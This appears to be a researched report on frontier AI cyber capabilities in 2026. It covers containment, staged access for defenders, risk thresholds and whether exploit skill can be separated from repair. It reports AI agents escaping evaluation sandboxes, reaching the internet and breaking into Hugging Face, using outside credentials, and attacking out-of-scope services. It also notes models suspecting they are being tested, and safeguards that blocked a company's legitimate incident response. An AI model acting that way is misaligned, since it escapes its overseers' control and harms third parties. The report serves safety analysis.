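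Outsiders have checked only part of this work. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so their investigation couldn't test later repairs. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would help test its defenses. The researchers will use their own methods but OpenAI's models, so they may not find what those models miss or withhold. Anthropic also plans an independent review with METR.

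### What changed after July

OpenAI began by adding independent barriers. Risky code written by its models now has to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the code from the real one. Two separate systems restrict network access, so an agent would have to defeat both. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions. When staff receive one of the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

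An incident on 20 September tested these measures. A model in training exploited a configuration mistake to reach the internet and put questions to a public chatbot. It had been trying to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool had returned nothing useful. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*.

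OpenAI suspended training for the rest of the month and had teams of its strongest models attack isolated copies of its own infrastructure. It gave them source code, configuration details and goals such as reaching an outside server. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes what they found, including ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways for isolated agents to communicate. The agents also found a flaw in the compression software Brotli that affects widely used programs such as Node.js and Envoy. Repairing such a flaw protects many organizations besides OpenAI. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes.

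In October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that fully separating data centers from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, and doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's plan is less drastic because it keeps some outside connections, which staff need to run and monitor experiments. A model could escape through any of these connections, so they need especially careful testing.

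Anthropic had started making changes earlier, in April, when it made hardening its defenses a company-wide priority and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It blocked outgoing network traffic by default, retired some shared internal services and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights. But it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July took place in an outside evaluator's environment where someone had left internet access open, so Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment.

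Searching the sandbox's code for flaws would not have prevented those breaches and might have missed OpenAI's configuration mistake in September. Developers therefore have to test the running system as well as the code, and repeat the test whenever the settings change. Anthropic now asks evaluators to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed and that each task is solvable, because many of the July tasks were not.

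### Whether the changes worked

The clearest results concern detection. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity, knowing what to look for, the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox. The September alert is better evidence because it came from a new incident, though the delay in stopping the run gave the model far longer than 15 minutes to act.

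Anthropic has measured containment more directly by searching records of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox to reach outside resources. Models had exploited several configuration mistakes, but without compromising anything beyond the sandbox. The search used automated monitors, which could have missed something, and the result depends partly on how hard the models tried to escape.

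The flaws OpenAI's agents found in October show that scanning works, but a count of discoveries can't show how many flaws remain. A better measure would compare how often the same model escapes before and after the repairs, given the same time and budget. A stronger model would then have to repeat the test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous testing of this kind by teams of the company's strongest models. It also says that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models, and OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with access to tools.

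## Can defenders be given the skill first?

An AI developer can give other defenders a head start over attackers by deciding who may use its newest model and when, though it can't get a head start over the model itself. This staged access is meant to give defenders the advantage that the hospital had in the PictureBox race when only defenders searched faster. The advantage lasts until attackers have an equally good model, which has recently taken four to seven months or somewhat longer, and it helps only the defenders who are given access.

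### From a closed group to vetted users

Anthropic began with a closed group, Project Glasswing. When Anthropic expanded the group in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. A small group is easy to supervise, but the company expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the best tools.

A developer can reach more defenders by vetting individual applicants or by releasing a public model that refuses advanced requests. Anthropic now does both with one underlying model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version, Fable 5.2, blocks requests for exploit writing and penetration testing (simulated attacks to find weaknesses), and an older model answers them instead. Vetted users can get Mythos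 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

Some customers get the results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, runs Mythos 5.2 on the code of business customers who haven't been through the vetting. Anthropic thinks the risk drops sharply when users receive a patch or another specific defensive output, SecurityWeek reports. This approach works best if customers scan only their own code, since a report on someone else's program could also help an attacker.

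OpenAI's vetting program, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table compares them with the three tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, using the rules in place at the end of November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Defense Access, for work such as malware analysis and confirming flaws | Daybreak Blue, for similar work |
| Strongest general model with fewer refusals for individuals | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol |
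| Organizations only | Red Team Access, for exploit writing (up to 75 users); Specialized Access, for attack tests on systems such as power grids (up to 25 users) | Daybreak Red, for advanced testing; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Checks on use | Identity checks, stored records, human review of automated alerts | Identity checks, hardware security keys, continuous monitoring |

Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access, and Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members into that tier in October. Both companies require users to have permission to test a system. Anthropic also forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data, and makes users replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. Replacing keys should limit the damage from stolen accounts, which criminals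 already use to run models at other people's expense.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in what they offer independent researchers. Anthropic gives approved individuals its strongest released model for defensive work. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra for individuals with Blue access. In a test of exploit writing, Astra with Blue access refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

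Blue had also made little difference to such requests in August. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of a set of sensitive requests and Blue answered about 2 percent. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue as Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, so most of the refusals probably came from the model's own training. Blue is meant for reviewing code and responding to attacks, though, and may help more with those tasks than these tests suggest.

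### How long the head start lasts

Rival companies can shorten defenders' head start by releasing similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already come close to that level in April. OpenAI does use filters to limit what its customers can do. Open-weight models are a more lasting problem, because anyone can remove their safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

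AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. AISI gave each model 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs on The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
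| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The range slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek's model, which trailed by more than seven months on the simulated network. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag may be a little shorter.

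The closed models in this comparison all came out before the large jump in April. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. If the same lag applied, such a model would have appeared between early August and early November 2026.

A later test suggests the strongest models are harder to catch up with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers a joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks, and it couldn't complete the hardest stages of exploit writing. Its safeguards didn't block any of the work. The US models may have included some newer than Mythos Preview, so the result doesn't show how many months Kimi K3 lags.

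A reasonable estimate of the head start is therefore four months for routine tasks and more than seven for long attacks and difficult exploits. Even the longer head start leaves defenders little time to spare. PHP's developers needed ten weeks to repair the flaws behind PHP2Shell, and the median organization in Verizon's study then took 43 days to fix a flaw fully. At those speeds, fixing a flaw that a defender found on the first day would take almost four months, which could use up all of the shorter head start.

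### Whether small models find the same flaws

Defenders would have little head start if small, cheap models could already do what Mythos Preview does. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier writes that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's findings with a smaller model and a more sophisticated harness. He doesn't say how much code the smaller model had to search, which makes the claim hard to judge.

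Suppose that PictureBox consists of 10,000 functions, or short blocks of code, and that only one has a flaw, the missing size check. A small model recognizes the faulty function 90 percent of the time, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. On the whole program, it would produce about 500 false alarms. A model with the same 90 percent success rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 10. If a researcher tests the two models only on the faulty function, the results can't show this difference.

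Choosing which code to examine can also remove the hardest part of the search, because some flaws depend on how distant parts of a system work together. Anthropic makes this point about checking one service at a time, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

A good harness can make up for some of this. It could build a test file for each of the 500 suspicious functions and keep only the functions that crash, so the false alarms would waste only computing time. Cheap models also allow many more attempts. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. But repetition doesn't help a model that can't recognize the flaw at all, and PictureBox's missing permission check wouldn't cause a crash for the harness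 to detect.

Anthropic's own evidence gives the skeptics some support. Help Net Security reports that, in tests by an unnamed security firm, at least one other frontier model found each of five in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found, and all the others missed the rest. However, these were frontier models, not small ones. Small models with good harnesses probably find many of the same flaws, especially memory errors, but showing that they can replace the larger model would require a search of whole programs that counts every false alarm.

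### A model of when to release

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *The Oracle's Gambit* to ask how much of a head start a laboratory should give defenders before releasing a model to everyone else. The laboratory moves first. It can give defenders a head start of some number of weeks, release the model publicly with no head start, or withhold it from both sides. A defender and an attacker then race over the same flaws.

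Each side can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backward from the patch once it is out. A better AI model raises the chance that each attempt succeeds. If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview, for example, has a 31 percent chance of finding the flaw and a 26 percent chance of writing the exploit, which takes:

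1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

The same calculation for each side, with a single flaw and no copying from the patch, shows why the order of access matters.

| Who has Mythos Preview (the others have Opus 4.6) | Defender releases a fix | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

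Giving the model to both sides makes both faster, but the attacker gains more because the defender has more steps to complete. Only early access puts the fix ahead of the exploit. The laboratory doesn't wait forever, because it also loses something for every week it holds the model back:

laboratory's payoff = defender's welfare − cost of delay per week × weeks of delay

When attackers and defenders competed over two flaws, the best head start for defenders with Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. It lowered attack frequency to 0.27, from 0.34 under public release. With one flaw, the best head start was about half as long. Landolt and colleagues also varied their estimates of the AI models' abilities. Some period of early access was best in 80 to 95 percent of the simulated cases, depending on which pair of models they compared.

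The 168-day figure is too uncertain to serve as a recommendation. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate the chances of success while playing five different security experts. They had no data on the losses from delay, so they picked a value from the range in which a limited head start comes out best. For these reasons, they present the length as approximate and rely more on the finding that defenders should get the model first.

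That finding rests on two favorable assumptions. The first is that there is only one defender, who gets the AI model at once, whereas most real organizations don't get it early and have to wait for someone else's fix. The second is that there are no competing laboratories. The head start of about five and a half months falls within the lag that AISI measured, so an open-weight model could end it early. The analysis also leaves out a public version that refuses dangerous requests, which is how Anthropic has kept Mythos's full skill from the public for longer than 168 days.

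### Who has to wait

Governments can decide which countries get access. In June, a US export control order made Anthropic suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that after the government approved it on 26 June, the company restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations, while its international partners were still waiting. A fix from an American company also protects its foreign customers, but a foreign software maker without the model has to search its own code with weaker tools.

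The rules also favor established firms. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers meant for exploit writing, though it often takes an exploit to convince a maintainer that a flaw is serious. To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation, a recent CVE credit or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and document recent work. Small open-source projects may not have time to apply. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund, started in August, to help secure open-source software. Money can pay for scans and repairs, but volunteers still have to review the results.

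Refusals can hinder even a well-known company in an emergency. While investigating the July break-in, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions and wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because, the company said, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, while Schneier writes that OpenAI's were blocked too.

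Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model they can run themselves ready before an attack, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

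Vetting solves part of this problem. Anthropic's Defense Access covers incident response, but the company aims only to answer applications within two days, so a defender has to apply before it needs help. By default, Anthropic also stores every participant's data to check for misuse. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to send its attackers' logs to an outsider or get an exemption first. An open-weight model avoids both difficulties, and staged access can't easily match that advantage.

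### Schneier's case against control

Schneier thinks that attempts to control AI are futile and that policy should turn to defense. His list of such attempts includes limiting models to selected users, blocking certain requests, export controls, kill switches and pauses in research. Most of them apply in only one country, and most don't affect models that people run on their own computers. He writes that any US lead is only a few months. The restrictions also keep good tools from defenders such as Hugging Face. He wants the US government to make clear that it won't ban models with advanced cyber skill.

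He also argues that, in the longer term, people will use newer models to attack software that older models wrote, so defenders will always need the newest ones. He sees no way to allow defense without also allowing attack, so he would accept the risk that attackers benefit too.

The case for delay starts from much the same estimate of the lead. A flaw that defenders repair during those months stays repaired after attackers catch up, and Glasswing's partners have repaired many. Delay is also easier to reverse, because a developer can widen access at any time but can't take back weights it has published. In June, Anthropic added that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level skill, so releasing the model then would have given criminals the skill too.

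The PictureBox race and Landolt and colleagues' calculation both suggest that a few months can matter, so Schneier's conclusion that control is futile is too strong. He also wrote that Kimi K3's performance rivaled that of its US competitors, but the later government tests did not support this for cyber tasks. He is right, though, that a head start doesn't help defenders who can't use it. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

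Much therefore depends on whether vetting can grow quickly enough. OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organizations and people that Anthropic expects to need such tools. More precise safeguards would help defenders who never apply. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than its predecessor. Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards just as robust, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

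### The model inside the company

Restricting who can use a model has no effect on what the model does while its developer trains and tests it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, running in an evaluation (OpenAI, 2026), so the break-in could have happened even if OpenAI had vetted every customer perfectly.

Delay can extend the time when a developer runs its strongest model only on its own computers, before most outsiders can study it. Developers often have such a model anyway. Zvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic has an internal model beyond Mythos 5.2, though he describes the two as reasonably close in ability. *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves this risk out because its only attacker is a person or group waiting for access.

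Inside the company, safety depends on containment and on how the model behaves. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. In most of them, a model could complete the task only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior outside tests harder to predict.

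The same concern applies to vetted customers, who receive the models with the fewest refusals. Even if a bank's security team is honest, its agent can attack a supplier that nobody asked it to test. ETV Bharat reports that, without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting out-of-scope services in 99.93 percent of OpenAI's tests, compared with 94.49 percent for its predecessor. With the instructions OpenAI uses in deployment, it reportedly avoided doing so in every test. At the 99.93 percent rate, the agent would still attack something out of scope in about 70 of 100,000 similar runs.

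## How is the skill classified, and should it be divided?

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Cyber for what a customer might do with it and for what it might do unasked, because the company's safety rules treat cyber skill as a source of both dangers. Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for cyber skill. The two companies' strongest models can do much the same things, so this difference comes from how each company classifies the risk.

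### What the rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. It concerns only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and gives each a High and a Critical threshold.

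| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With no human help, the model builds zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems; or, given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
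| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model from theft, guard against misuse when it releases the model, and guard against misalignment when it uses the model widely inside the company | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

Both levels cover misuse and autonomy. At High, OpenAI expects attackers to automate more of their work, and it also worries about a model that can act for a long time without direction. Such a model might get past the sandbox and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to track every other risk. At Critical, OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets.

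Cybersecurity is the only one of the three categories in which a High rating by itself calls for safeguards against misalignment. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment inside the company but finds the thresholds worrying, especially the one for cybersecurity, because setting it too high would delay the misalignment safeguards as well.

OpenAI also studies a separate ability to replicate, acquire resources and resist shutdown, which it defines as something a model does without using skills from the tracked categories. This definition excludes a model that spreads by breaking into computers, which is probably the most likely route, so the cyber category would have to cover that case.

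OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document the company has for legal purposes, treats cyber offense and loss of control as separate risks. Its definition of loss of control includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". The break-in at Hugging Face would count under that definition, although OpenAI could still switch the agents off. The break-in was also plainly a cyberattack, so one incident can belong to both categories even though the framework separates them.

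Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, up to version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. It describes changes to the thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for cyber. The company publishes regular risk reports under this policy. A review on the security blog ai.rud.is (2026) found that the August report had no chapter, rating or threshold for offensive cyber, even though cyber was the largest single reason for changes in the document.

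Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers vulnerability discovery mainly under misalignment. Its long chapter on misaligned models in high-stakes settings includes sandboxing and the security of model weights. Anthropic deals with cyber misuse elsewhere, through its access program and a separate compliance framework. It published that framework, which covers cyber offense, to satisfy a California law.

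In June, Anthropic also proposed giving governments the power to block dangerous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the proposal listed large-scale vulnerability discovery as one of four catastrophic risks. Anthropic therefore wants the law to cover a risk for which its own scaling policy has no threshold. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors. But without a threshold, outsiders can't point to a level of cyber skill at which the policy would make the company stop.

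Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the code, each signatory sets its own "clear and measurable" thresholds for acceptable risk and explains how they guide its decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) adds that signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether the risks are acceptable. Two companies could therefore follow the code and still set different thresholds for cyber skill.

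Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Google DeepMind among twelve companies with published policies. All the policies METR studied for the first edition, in 2024, used capability thresholds of some kind.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later.

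A model reaches the Critical threshold by meeting either of its two conditions, and OpenAI's published evidence is mostly about zero-day exploits. Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in the expert tests described earlier. Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported while OpenAI was testing it on 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

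The threshold requires "many" hardened critical systems, and these examples come from only a few, so the rating was partly a judgment call. Caution was reasonable, because if OpenAI had waited until Astra had broken many more systems, it would have run the model in the meantime without the safeguards the rating requires.

Astra reached the Critical level more because of its range and independence than because of a new kind of skill. OpenAI had already said that the High level includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. To be Critical, a model must also be able to do this across many systems and without human involvement.

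The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, which took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

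The rule doesn't settle whether OpenAI had to halt fully from 7 August or didn't have to halt at all until it had made the rating definite. Its larger weakness is that OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt, and no outsider has to agree. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of its board oversees them.

OpenAI chose separate safeguards for Astra against malicious users and against the model's own unauthorized actions, and the second set also applies inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the system may mistakenly stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some that have nothing to do with security.

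OpenAI has not lowered the rating since. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for its previous cyber model, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and had found 81 serious new flaws in Firefox. These results again come from only two pieces of software.

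In August OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. But *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, The Insider's Russian report on the November release, defines Critical essentially as the first half of the 2025 threshold.

### Who gains more overall

A company can judge a model dangerous without deciding whether attackers or defenders will gain more from models like it. Researchers have reached three different conclusions on that broader question.

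*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) concluded that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. It graded AI's effect on each step of attack and defense, from no demonstrated use to large-scale use in the real world. Attackers already used AI widely for scams and other attacks on people, but most AI attacks on software existed only in research. Defenders used AI to detect threats but seldom to sort and repair flaws.

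They expected attackers to have an advantage, in part because of the unequal positions of the two sides and the economics of attack. They also thought defenders could reverse it, partly through early access to new models, an approach Anthropic tried with Project Glasswing in 2026.

Much of this evidence is out of date, because criminals and states now use AI agents against real software and defenders use AI to find and repair large numbers of flaws. Joshua Saxe, the former Meta researcher quoted earlier, thinks defenders have gained more so far. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives some support to his view. It reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, though not all of these were necessarily repaired.

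Both verdicts could be right about different periods. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders have a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI has a reason to stress this advantage because it sells tools to defenders. But AISI measured a head start of several months, which fits the description.

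A third view is that the question has no single answer. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 more general claims about cyber conflict. He then asked how each would change as AI improved, from today's systems to ones that overcome what now look like hard limits. He identified 44 ways in which AI may affect the balance or the character of conflict, some helping attackers and others helping defenders. Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary.

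His arguments don't support a single verdict, and two of them show why. The first is that defenders can observe their own networks, and AI could help the PictureBox hospital read every alert, even at three in the morning. The second is that defense has to be reliable. The hospital can't install an AI-written patch that might stop its scanners, whereas a criminal whose AI-written exploit fails can try again. The same improvement in AI helps the hospital read alerts immediately, but helps it patch only once the patches are dependable.

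Lohn adds that people measure the balance in different ways, such as money spent, damage done or the power to threaten. Even the cost of an attack is uncertain, since estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of a million. AI could lower the cost of attacks on small firms while reducing the damage from attacks on large ones, and each side of the debate could then cite a measure that supports it.

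None of the three verdicts settles whether the skill adds to the risk of loss of control. Guo and colleagues define the risks they study as arising from intentional misuse, so their analysis does not cover an agent that attacks without being asked. Lohn's list of attackers runs from states to thrill seekers and includes no AI systems. The closest entry is the insider, who may mean well and who can do great damage with modest skill because he already has access. This describes the July agents fairly well, except that their skill was not modest. A laboratory would still have to contain an insider of this kind even if defenders were winning everywhere else.

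### Five parts of one skill

"Cyber skill" covers several tasks, and each looks different depending on which danger one has in mind.

| Part of the skill | To defenders | To those concerned with misuse | To those concerned with loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | They can repair software before an attack | Attackers get flaws that have no fix | A model can find ways out of its sandbox |
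| Writing fixes | Flaws close sooner | Little direct use, though a published fix reveals the flaw | Barriers get stronger, unless the model leaves a flaw in the fix |
| Building exploits | They can prove that a flaw matters and repair the worst first | A flaw becomes a working attack | A weakness becomes access |
| Moving through networks | They can test how far a break-in would spread | Attackers reach the valuable data | A model can reach credentials, more computers or model weights |
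| Acting without direction | Scanning and response can continue overnight | One person can attack hundreds of targets | An unauthorized action can go on with nobody watching |

Writing fixes is the only part of the skill that is mostly beneficial in every column. The exception, in the last column, is that a model might hide vulnerabilities in the code of safeguards, which OpenAI's framework lists as a way to undermine them.

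Acting without direction matters most for loss of control. A model that finds a way out of its sandbox has done its job if it reports the flaw, but it has acted without authorization if it goes on to exploit the flaw, collect passwords and move to another machine. The model's technical skill may be the same in both cases. Acting without direction also matters for misuse, but there a person chose to start the attack.

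### Can developers separate the parts?

If the parts of the skill could develop separately, a developer could build a model that finds and repairs flaws but can't exploit them. Most of the evidence suggests this is not possible for a strong general-purpose model.

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's ability emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, there was no separate hacking training to leave out. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing malicious code from the training data has a similar limit, because many attacks come from understanding how a system works, not from recalling an example, and an agent with tools can look up whatever its training left out. To write the missing check in PictureBox, a model has to understand that an oversized file will spill into neighboring memory,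 which is also the first thing it needs to know to attack the program.

OpenAI's specialized models offer a rough measure of how much of the skill is general. The Insider gives these scores on ExploitGym, the test of exploit writing described earlier:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (general-purpose) | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

The general-purpose Astra scored 10 points higher than the previous generation's specialist and only 6 points lower than the specialist of its own generation. General progress from one generation to the next therefore seems to matter more than specialization. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI may have changed more than the training between these models, but it counts against the idea that exploit writing is a skill developers can simply choose to add or leave out.

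Scores differ widely from task to task. In a table of the best results up to early 2026, Zhuo and colleagues report 78.8 percent on a test of repairing ordinary programming errors, 22.3 percent on a test of repairing security flaws and 28.9 percent on a test of triggering known security flaws. The gaps suggest that skill at ordinary repair doesn't fully carry over to security, which is a reason to train models specifically for security work. They don't show that developers can train one ability and hold back another, because the tests differ in difficulty and the models are now out of date.

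Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also hard to separate in practice because people often need an exploit to confirm the flaw. PHP's developers verified the flaw behind PHP2Shell partly through Calif's demonstration attack. A crash is enough to confirm many memory errors, so a model can confirm those without building a complete attack. But confirming PictureBox's missing permission check means opening another patient's scans, which is the attack itself.

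Developers have had more success separating the parts of the skill when people use a model. Anthropic acknowledges that many cyber abilities serve both good and harmful purposes, but its filters can still treat requests differently. The company gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated attacks, five times each, at three levels of user access. With ordinary access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 and the model completed the other 4. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34, according to Help Net Security.

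The model and its skill stayed the same throughout, and only the filters changed. The filters worked well, but 8 percent of the attacks still succeeded with access meant only for defense.

Training can also change what a model will do without reducing what it can do. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's decision to reject one of its actions. GPT-6 Cyber is likewise better at writing exploits than its predecessor and takes fewer steps outside its task.

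This is the best evidence that developers can steer autonomy separately from technical skill, but it's weaker than it looks from the figures, for two reasons. AISI found that an early version of Astra completed unrequested attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Insider reports that OpenAI still worries that its models might recognize a test and behave differently. Someone with a model's weights can also cheaply train it to stop refusing, while its skill tends to last.

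Repair may also be easier to steer. A developer can reward a model for patches that pass hard tests and give customers the patches without the model. Developers also choose how much persistence and independence to train into a model, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the July attack.

It therefore makes sense to measure the skill as a whole but use separate safeguards for misuse and loss of control. A developer that finds a model very good at discovering flaws should assume that the model can also exploit them, unless strong tests show otherwise. Filters and vetting can then limit what people do with the model, while containment and training can limit what it does unasked. OpenAI's framework already comes close to this. Anthropic uses many of the same safeguards, but outsiders would know when they must apply if its scaling policy had a cyber threshold.

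### Should defenders train agents to attack?

Zhuo and colleagues go further and want defenders to train agents specifically for attack. They argue that the shortage of skilled people protected most organizations for years, because tailored attacks cost too much to be worthwhile, and that AI agents remove this protection. Filters and refusals won't restore it, since attackers can use open-weight models or build their own. Defenders can't tell from a list of flaws which ones attackers will use or how they will combine them, but an agent that attacks the defenders' own systems can help predict that.

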